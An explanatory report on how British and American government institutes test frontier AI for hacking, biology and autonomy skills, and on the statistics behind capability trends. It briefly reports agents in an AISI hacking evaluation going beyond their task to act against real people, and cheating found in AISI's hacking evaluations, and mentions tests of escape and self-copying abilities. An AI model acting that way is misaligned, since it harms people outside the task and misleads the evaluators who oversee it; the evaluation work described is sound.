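# Trends in security-relevant AI capabilities, 2023 to 2025, and how governments measure them

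## Which government bodies test frontier AI, and what do they test for?

In November 2023, governments began testing advanced AI models for skills that bear on national security, including breaking into computers, giving expert help with dangerous chemistry and biology, and working through long tasks without supervision. Most of what the public knows from this testing comes from two bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart is a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards. The centre is now on its third name. Its second, used from June 2025 until the autumn of 2026, was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both bodies measure what models can do, report to developers and other parts of government,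 and publish some of their findings, but neither is a regulator.

The fullest public record is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 after two years of tests on more than 30 models. One of its main findings is that the length of hacking task a model can finish alone, measured in the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. How reliable such a figure is depends a good deal on who ran the tests, what they tested and which version of the model they used.

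### Models, agents and dual-use skills

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable in existence when it is released. A frontier model from 2023 was unremarkable by 2025. Nearly all the models that governments test are large language models, which take in text (and often images) and produce text. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do. The testers state how many attempts the model gets, how much it may write, and which tools it can use.

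A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, engineers build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. A model that uses a scaffold to work through many steps towards a goal, without a person directing each one, is called an agent. For example, an agent asked to fetch a file from a locked server might list the programs running on the server, find an old one with a known flaw, write code to exploit the flaw, and try something else when the code fails. An agent's test score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold.

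Most of the skills under test are dual-use, meaning that they can serve good or bad ends. The clearest example is finding flaws in software, which defenders do to patch them and attackers do to write programs that exploit them. Both must read the code and notice the mistake, which is the hard part, so a test of that skill cannot show which of them a model will end up helping. American policy has to address both uses. In *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, President Trump told agencies to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and distributes patches, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the strongest models where appropriate. He also told agencies to determine how good those models are at attack.

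Biology has the same difficulty, because advice on why a cell culture keeps dying would help someone trying to grow a pathogen as much as it helps a doctoral student.

### The institutes and their changes of name

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, the month of the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. AISI describes itself as the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The new name emphasises crime and national security, but AISI's work remained broader. In December 2025 it was still reporting on how well chatbots change people's political opinions and how many Britons rely on them for emotional support. It also works on hacking, which it calls "cyber"; chemistry and biology; autonomy, meaning whether models can do simplified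 versions of AI research and of copying themselves to other computers; the abilities a model would need to escape human control; and developers' safeguards against misuse.

The American body also dates from 2023, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration first considered renaming it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and an early draft of the announcement left its responsibilities largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June 2025, a few days after saying of AI that "We're not going to regulate it," Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, instead named it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" altogether. CAISI stayed inside NIST and kept testing models under voluntary agreements, but its remit shifted towards industry and rivalry with other states.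 NIST (2025) described it as industry's "primary point of contact" within the government, and ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* listed among its new tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

The centre got its third name after Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order left existing legal definitions alone for the time being, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?*, and some agencies were still saying "AI" in December, when Giella (2026) wrote *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The mandate on NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation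 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" for "AI". The centre is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also assesses adversary countries' systems, including for hidden backdoors.

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, created a separate, classified process for measuring models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work in consultation with NIST. The NSA is therefore now responsible for the most sensitive American hacking tests, while CAISI keeps the unclassified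 testing.

The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had no permanent director at the time. The Commerce Department had hired and dismissed one within days in April, and a successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could soften the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding.

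### The other agencies involved

Both institutes work with other organisations. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (for Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from across the American government who can take part in evaluations and who regularly comment on them. The arrangement makes sense because a measurement agency has no particular reason to employ people who know how nerve agents are made or what state-backed hackers can do. The centre's mandate names the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies as partners in designing the tests.

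AISI's main partner in Britain is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on computer security. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the NCSC alongside the defence science agencies as working closely with AISI. The NCSC also helped when agents in one of AISI's hacking evaluations went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people, an incident AISI disclosed in August 2026. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring runs live and reviewed the design of the tests. It was able to resume most of the work by the start of October.

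Other countries have since set up institutes too. Ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, now belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members finished their first joint guidance on testing in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Several of them use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, which makes their methods somewhat easier to compare.

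### How testers get access

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so testers can examine one without permission. CAISI has assessed several Chinese open-weight models. The leading American models are closed, so testers need the developer's consent to examine them.

The two institutes began testing models together in late 2024, after the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August. They started with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in what NIST called a "joint pre-deployment" test. Staff from both institutes examined the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, tried to get past its safeguards, and gave Anthropic their findings before its public release. In December, the institutes published the results of a second joint test, which examined OpenAI's o1 in the same three areas.

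Testing of this kind has since become routine. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). AISI's total of more than 30 can't be compared directly with CAISI's because it counts systems rather than evaluations.

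Developers usually give testers a connection to the model rather than the model itself. AISI sends its questions and tasks through a programming interface to a particular checkpoint, a saved version of a model that the developer may go on changing. Sometimes the checkpoint has different safeguards from the version later released to the public. This can be deliberate, because a model that refuses to write an attack program scores the same as one that can't, so testers who want to measure the skill need a version that will try. American developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Testers separately assess how hard the safeguards are to defeat, using the finished product.

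Developers limit what AISI can do with their models. AISI often cannot fine-tune a model (train it further on a chosen task), although a determined adversary who obtained the model could. AISI gives this as one reason its results may understate what models can do.

CAISI's agreements also provide for testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use material they could not put on an ordinary computer. Under the June 2026 order, a developer may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out any licensing requirement. White House officials said the framework was complete by its August deadline, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

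Developers can also withdraw their consent to testing, and in AISI's case a foreign government had a say in whether they did. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted 17 days. AISI could do little about it because it has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, concluded that the institute can no longer take early access for granted.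 The risk for measuring trends is that the newest models will be missing from the data.

### The kinds of test

AISI's tests run, roughly, from the artificial to the lifelike:

- Question sets, which software can grade: AISI has more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, and for hacking it uses small puzzles in which the model must find a hidden piece of text.
- Long written tasks, in which the model produces something like a full set of instructions for a laboratory experiment and graders score it against a checklist.
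- Agent tasks, in which an agent works in a realistic, open-ended setting such as a cyber range, a simulated network of computers that it tries to break into.
- Expert red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker and may spend hours looking for a way past a model's safeguards.
- Studies with human participants, in which, for example, novices attempt a task with a model's help while a control group has only the internet.

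Tests further down the list come closer to what governments worry about, but each result takes more time and work. AISI normally runs every automated task ten times on every model, but it could hardly put a new group of novices through weeks of laboratory work for every new model. The long trend lines therefore come mostly from the upper part of the list, and the studies with people are an occasional check on whether the scores mean anything outside the test. Methods for that check are still being developed. CAISI published draft guidance on measuring uplift, its term for the extra ability that a model gives its user, only in November 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating AI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and is taking comments until February 2027.

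### What the public cannot see

AISI pools the results in its trend data and does not name models or companies, saying it wants to show the general direction rather than rank products. It also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, since a precise description of a test for weapons-related skills could help someone who wants to cause harm. Both reasons are sensible, but an outsider who sees a line jump in mid-2025 cannot tell which model caused it, look up how the developer trained that model, or rerun the tasks.

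CAISI used to be more open about individual models and named the Chinese ones it assessed. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking the White House to let publication resume. NIST's list of the centre's news includes the guidance on uplift and an item on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, so the AP slightly overstated the pause when it described the centre in November as having stopped publishing its research.

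The NSA's benchmark is classified, and so is the threshold at which a model becomes "covered". In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside party able to catch a mistake. Liu proposed using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. They take no money from AI developers and already have secure facilities, so they could check the NSA's work while keeping the classified information secret.

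Even the unclassified documents have been hard to obtain. The White House announced in August that its voluntary framework was finished but did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, as Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit organisation, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration has since declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

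## How are test results turned into a trend?

Each attempt at a test ends in a pass, a fail or a mark. Testers turn thousands of these results into a trend, such as "doubling every eight months", by combining each model's results into one number, plotting that number against the model's release date, and drawing a line through the best models. AISI and CAISI use four kinds of number between them: success rates, scores relative to human experts, time horizons, and an ability score based on statistical methods used for school exams. The choice affects how fast progress appears to be. An improvement from 91% to 99% looks small as a success rate, but on CAISI's ability scale it is as large as an improvement from 9% to 50%.

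### Success rates

AISI normally gives a model ten attempts at each task. If the model succeeds in three of them, its success rate on that task is 0.3. Its score on a set of tasks is the average of these rates, so every task counts equally, whether an expert would need five minutes for it or a day.

AISI also reports a standard error, which indicates how far the average might be off by chance. AISI calculates it by dividing the standard deviation of the task success rates by the square root of the number of tasks. Suppose a model always solves 25 of 50 tasks and never solves the other 25. Its average is 50%, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and the standard error is 0.5/√50, or about 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 36% to 64%. The uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the set, so four times as many tasks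 would halve the width of this interval, but more attempts per task would not narrow it.

The right error bar depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, explains that the simple formula is valid for the wider population but gives needlessly wide intervals for the fixed set. Governments want to know about hacking in general, not just AISI's puzzles, so AISI's wider bars seem right. But the formula assumes that tasks are independent. If ten tasks are variants of one puzzle, a model will tend to pass or fail them together, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

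An average can also hide how consistent a model is. In NIST's example, a group of models scored roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions. On word problems about simple tables, a model tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong. On questions about whether arguments were logically valid, the same model was more likely to give different answers to the same question. A model with a 30% chance of solving each task has a 97% chance of solving any given task at least once in ten independent attempts, while a model that always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the rest does no better with more attempts. Both average 30%, but the first is much more useful to an attacker who can retry after failing.

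AISI plots models by release date and draws a step line that follows the best score so far. A weak new model can't lower the line, but a lucky score stays in it until another model beats it, and AISI warns against reading much into small differences. The dates, on the other hand, may lead AISI to understate the pace of improvement. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later, possibly improved checkpoint but plotted it at the original release date, which can make early models look better than they were at release.

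Success rates are hard to use for tracking progress over a long period, mainly because they cannot exceed 100%. As models approach that limit, the trend line flattens even if the models are improving as fast as before.

### Scores relative to human experts

A success rate of 61% means little by itself, because the people who write a test decide how hard it is. AISI therefore has specialists answer its chemistry and biology questions, and reports how far a model's score is above or below theirs, as a proportion of theirs:

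relative score = (model's score − experts' score) / experts' score

The experts scored 38% on the biology questions. In 2022 models were at −0.4, a score of about 23%. By 2025 the best were at +0.6, or about 61%. "60% above experts" therefore describes a lead of 23 percentage points on these questions, and does not mean that the model is 60% better at biology.

The size of a model's relative lead depends heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of 38%, a perfect score would be 163% higher. Experts scored 64% on one of AISI's tests of advice about laboratory photographs, so no model could score more than 56% above them on that test. Relative scores from different tests therefore can't show in which subject models are further ahead.

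The baseline is an estimate, and a different panel of experts could have scored differently. If the experts had scored 42% instead of 38%, the same model would be 45% above them. AISI designed the questions to be difficult, which helps keep the experts' scores low and leaves room for large leads. Its experts also include some professionals without a doctorate, such as people with four or more years in biosecurity policy.

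### Time horizons

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, developed the measure behind the "doubling every eight months" figure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty in hours of human work, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

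The method starts by measuring how long tasks take people. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. The shortest take a second or so, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, and some take many hours. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the longer tasks, and METR's own staff timed themselves on the very short ones. The team used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Each task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the *n* times multiplied together. One unusually slow person affects this less than an ordinary average.

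Then each model attempts every task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to its passes and failures:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *p* is the probability that the model succeeds and *t* is the task's human time. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. Fitting the curve gives two numbers for each model, *h* and *β*. When a task's human time equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope, *β*, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the human time at which the same curve predicts 80% success.

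The 80% horizons in the paper were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. For a model with an 80% horizon of 20 minutes and a 50% horizon of 100 minutes, the odds of success fall from 4 to 1 at 20 minutes to even at 100 minutes. Task length doubles about 2.3 times over that range, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.8, and the model should succeed about 35% of the time at 200 minutes. With horizons then doubling every seven months, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimated that models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of a given length about 14 months after they could do them half the time.

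Among tasks at the length of a model's 50% horizon, there may be some that the model always solves and others that it never solves. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* points out that an 80% horizon can therefore have two meanings. It can be the length at which a model has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty, which is roughly what METR calculates, or the length at which it has an 80% chance of solving a task picked at random. The second is more demanding, because the random task may be one that the model never solves. According to the essay, published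 80% horizons are off by about an order of magnitude for this reason.

METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeating the whole analysis on randomly redrawn data. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew families of similar tasks, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, to account for models tending to pass or fail similar tasks together. The team is more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every horizon but leaves the slope largely unchanged.

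AISI applies the method to its own hacking tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's set. A horizon is ambiguous unless the token budget, success rate and type of task are quoted with it.

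### The arithmetic of doubling times

If something doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year. A doubling time of eight months gives a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. A doubling time of 4.7 months, AISI's later estimate for hacking tasks, gives about 5.9. After two years, a horizon of ten minutes would grow to 80 minutes at the slower rate and to nearly six hours at the faster one.

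Errors in a trend's slope affect a projection more than errors in its level. Kwa and colleagues start from OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, and a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, reaching a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, takes eight doublings, or about 4.8 years. The projected date would be only 0.6 years later if every measured horizon were twice the true value, but 4.8 years later if the true doubling time were twice as long.

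Doubling times can be short even when models' success rates rise only slightly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which applies the method to workers' ratings of AI on labour-market tasks, explains that if a model does nearly as well on long tasks as on short ones, its curve is almost flat, and a slight upward shift moves the 50% point to much longer tasks. If each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by only 1.1, raising the success rate at a given length from 50% to 55% more than quadruples the horizon. With the figure of 1.8 from the earlier example, the same improvement lengthens it by about a quarter. For this reason, the paper uses the change in success rates as its preferred measure of progress. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) instead applies a cut-off, excluding a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half the models,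 doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

### CAISI's ability scale

CAISI's method needs no human times. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed to work out from a set of exam results both how able each student is and how hard each question is. A question that only the strongest students answer correctly must be hard, and a student who answers hard questions must be strong. In CAISI's version the probability that model *i* succeeds on question *j* is

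p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the question's difficulty and σ is again the logistic function. The fit finds the abilities and difficulties that best account for all the results at once.

CAISI stretches this scale in its charts so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten, as in chess ratings. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure.

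| Ability minus difficulty, in points | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| −800 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| −400 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| +400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| +800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

A model that goes from 9% to 50% on a task has gained about 400 points. Another 400 takes it from 50% to 91%, and 400 more from 91% to 99%. The scale does not flatten near the top as success rates do, at least while models still get some questions wrong. The conversion is exact only for questions of equal difficulty. In a mixed set, some questions are so easy or so hard that a 400-point gain barely changes the success rate on them, so an average that rises from 9% to 50% implies a gain of more than 400 points.

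IRT can also put models on one scale when they have taken different tests, as long as there is enough overlap. A model that took only the old tests can be compared with one that took only the new ones if other models took both. CAISI's chart of overall capability combines results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models, including benchmarks it now treats as historical. CAISI fits a separate IRT model for hacking. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro took only some of the questions in one hacking benchmark, and CAISI used IRT to estimate its score on the whole benchmark as 32%.

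CAISI calculates the trend by fitting a straight line by least squares, separately for American and Chinese models. It includes only frontier models, meaning those with a higher ability score than any earlier model from the same country. The trend starts with o1 because frontier models began to "reason" at that point, working through a problem in writing before they answer. It therefore describes progress since late 2024, not 2023.

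The shaded area around the line is a 95% Working–Hotelling band. CAISI rejects, at the 95% level, any straight line that leaves the band at any point. Because the band covers the whole line at once, it is wider than an interval calculated for one date at a time. It shows the uncertainty about the line, and individual models can fall outside it. The calculation assumes that the trend is straight, so a narrow band is not evidence that progress will continue along the line.

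### Where the numbers are weakest

**The choice of tasks** affects all four measures. METR's method partly corrects for near-duplicates by giving each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√n, so a family of nine counts as three tasks. AISI's plain average has no such correction. But reweighting can't fix an unrepresentative set. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and revised some of the old ones. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Noise, a change of testing software and a slightly different selection of models contributed, but METR attributes most of the change in trend to new tasks that probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones. The new doubling time was just inside the old confidence interval, which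 began at 129 days, but this is weak reassurance because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and METR's two sets overlap substantially.

**Human times** are often estimated rather than measured, particularly for the long tasks that matter most for the newest models. METR's enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it has measured human times for only five of them. AISI has timed experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. Measured times are probably too short, because METR counts only successful attempts, and more than half of the attempts at longer tasks often failed. But the people METR hires are new to the material, which makes their times longer. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real tasks from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models'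 success rates fitted the contractors' times better, so a horizon of two hours is closer to two hours of a newcomer's work than of an experienced employee's.

Errors in the human completion times affect the estimated time horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If every human time is double its true value, every horizon also doubles, but the slope of the trend stays the same. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, for example because stronger people took on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler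 could not test for this without more data from METR.

The same multiple of human time also adds more difficulty for a model at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates from METR's data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, instead of assuming a steady rise with its logarithm. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Between 2023 and 2025, the best models' horizons on AISI's hacking tasks passed through much of the range from 2 to 30 minutes. If those tasks behave like METR's, which nobody has shown, part of the measured growth came from a range in which longer tasks are barely harder for AI.

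A single ability score cannot show that a model is good at some things and poor at others. CAISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on two hacking benchmarks. On ExploitBench, where a model must build attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. On a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Mythos Preview scored 66%, a difference within the margin of error. No single gap in ability fits both results, so the fitted score is a compromise that depends on which tests are included.

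Time horizons have the same defect, because they use human time as the single dimension of difficulty. The task that METR's maintainers found simplest, writing short comments in ten files, took them under five minutes, yet three models failed at it in about 30 attempts. NIST similarly found that the difficulty labels writers gave to a set of graduate-level science questions were only weakly related to how hard 22 models found them. IRT avoids that mismatch by estimating difficulty from the models' own results, but its scores have no everyday meaning. A policymaker can picture a task that takes an expert eight hours, but would need to know which tasks a 400-point gain corresponds to before learning much about risk from it.

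Few models determine a trend line, because only record-setting models count. METR's enlarged set had 11 of them. With so few, the starting date makes a large difference. With the new tasks, the doubling time is 131 days counting from 2023 and 89 days counting from 2024. AISI checked its 4.7-month estimate by leaving out one model at a time and got between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the result. That check can't show whether an exponential is the right curve. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares constant exponential growth with two curves whose growth rate rises. The average date for a one-month horizon is September 2028 with constant exponential growth, and November 2027 and January 2028 with the other two curves.

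The measurements are also least certain for the newest models, which most affect where a trend line seems to be heading. Once a model solves nearly all of the longest tasks, the results don't show how long a task would have to be before its success rate started to fall. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, and by May 2026 it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) described the capabilities that matter for AI research and development as "getting harder to measure". AISI has only six hacking tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Without AISI's cap on tokens, the latest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon for them.

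## How fast did models improve at separate hacking tasks?

AISI measures models' hacking skills mainly with a set of self-contained tasks. In late 2023, the best models succeeded in fewer than 9% of their attempts at apprentice-level tasks, which AISI designs for people early in a security career. By 2025, the figure was about 50%. Over roughly the same period, models' time horizons on these tasks doubled about every eight months. Estimates from 2026 put the doubling time considerably shorter.

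### The tasks and their four levels

The tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles, a format from hacking competitions in which the player must find a piece of hidden text called the flag. In one common kind of puzzle, a website passes whatever a visitor types straight to its database. A player who notices this can type a database command where the site expects a name and get back records that contain the flag. Software compares the player's answer with the flag, so no grader has to judge how good the attack was.

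AISI calls these tasks "narrow" because each tests a particular skill, such as attacking websites, breaking weak encryption, or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). A real intrusion would need many of these skills in sequence, on several machines. AISI tests that combination separately, on its cyber ranges.

By July 2026 the full suite had 96 tasks, and AISI was using 70 of them to compare new models with old ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the number of those 70 at each of four levels, defined by the experience a person would need to complete the tasks.

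| Level | Experience needed | Typical people | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little or none in security, but some technical background | Data analysts, engineers | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years, or a technical specialism | Ransomware developers, analysts who monitor company networks | 19 |
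| Expert | 10 years or more | Veterans with deep knowledge of attack and defence | 8 |

AISI defines an apprentice as someone with one to three years' experience in the glossary of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, as in the table, but as someone with less than one year in the list of milestones at the front. A task's level is different from its length, since a puzzle may require rare knowledge and still take a veteran only an hour.

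### From apprentice to expert

At apprentice level, the best model's success rate was under 9% in late 2023, just over 10% in early 2024 and about 50% in 2025, according to AISI. Nearly all of the improvement came after early 2024. These rates are imprecise because they are based on few tasks. If AISI used the same 25 apprentice tasks in 2025, the standard error could have been as large as 10 percentage points, which would give a 95% interval of about 30% to 70%. Even the bottom of that range is more than three times the 2023 rate.

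No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Part of this rise may come from a change in the test. For the practitioner and expert results it published that month, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and included only models released since August 2025. Its longer series, which covers the two easier levels, uses 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The expert average is also based on very few tasks. In the 70-task set, it rises by 12.5 percentage points if a model goes from never solving one expert task to always solving it.

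Models also improved on the hardest tier of hacking tasks from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Their success rate rose from near zero to roughly 60%, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a collaboration with Irregular.

A higher average could mean that models solve new tasks or solve the same ones more often. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues separated the two in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), using 71 of AISI's tasks and ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts, so a single lucky success did not count. Newer models had more tasks within reach, solved those tasks more consistently, and used fewer tokens on them. The gains in reach and consistency were largest on the harder tasks.

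Progress was less even on individual tasks. Across a set of benchmarks that includes its hacking suite, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Some successes may not reflect hacking skill, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

### The eight-month doubling time

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that the 50% horizon on hacking tasks rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. Its fitted trend line doubles roughly every eight months.

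Growth appears slower than one doubling every eight months when calculated from the round numbers alone. Going from ten minutes to 60 in about 28 months is a sixfold increase, or about 2.6 doublings, which is one doubling every 11 months. Doubling every eight months would have produced 3.5 doublings in that time, or about elevenfold growth.

The endpoints are consistent with the fitted line because the early horizon was under ten minutes and the later one over an hour, so eleven months is the longest doubling time they allow. A rise from six minutes to 68, for example, is elevenfold and would mean a shorter doubling time. The line is also fitted to the record-setting models in between, and need not pass through the first or last of them. If the earliest model was unusually good for its date, growth between the endpoints will look slower than the slope of the line.

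AISI described eight months as an upper bound, so it thought the true doubling time was probably shorter. It based this trend on experts' estimates of how long each task would take a person, rather than timed attempts.

### The revision to 4.7 months

AISI had calculated the eight-month figure in November 2025 and got the same result for 50% and 80% horizons. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for 80% horizons, which it published that May. The eight-month trend begins in early 2023 and the 4.7-month trend in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, so the difference doesn't by itself show that progress suddenly accelerated between November and February.

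Both estimates can be right. If the horizon was already doubling every 4.7 months from late 2024, it doubled about twice by mid-2025. That leaves about 1.5 of the 3.5 doublings for the 19 months before late 2024, or roughly one a year. On this reading, progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, and AISI's first estimate averaged a slow period with a fast one. METR's software results show a similar pattern, with a shorter doubling time when measured from 2024 than from 2023.

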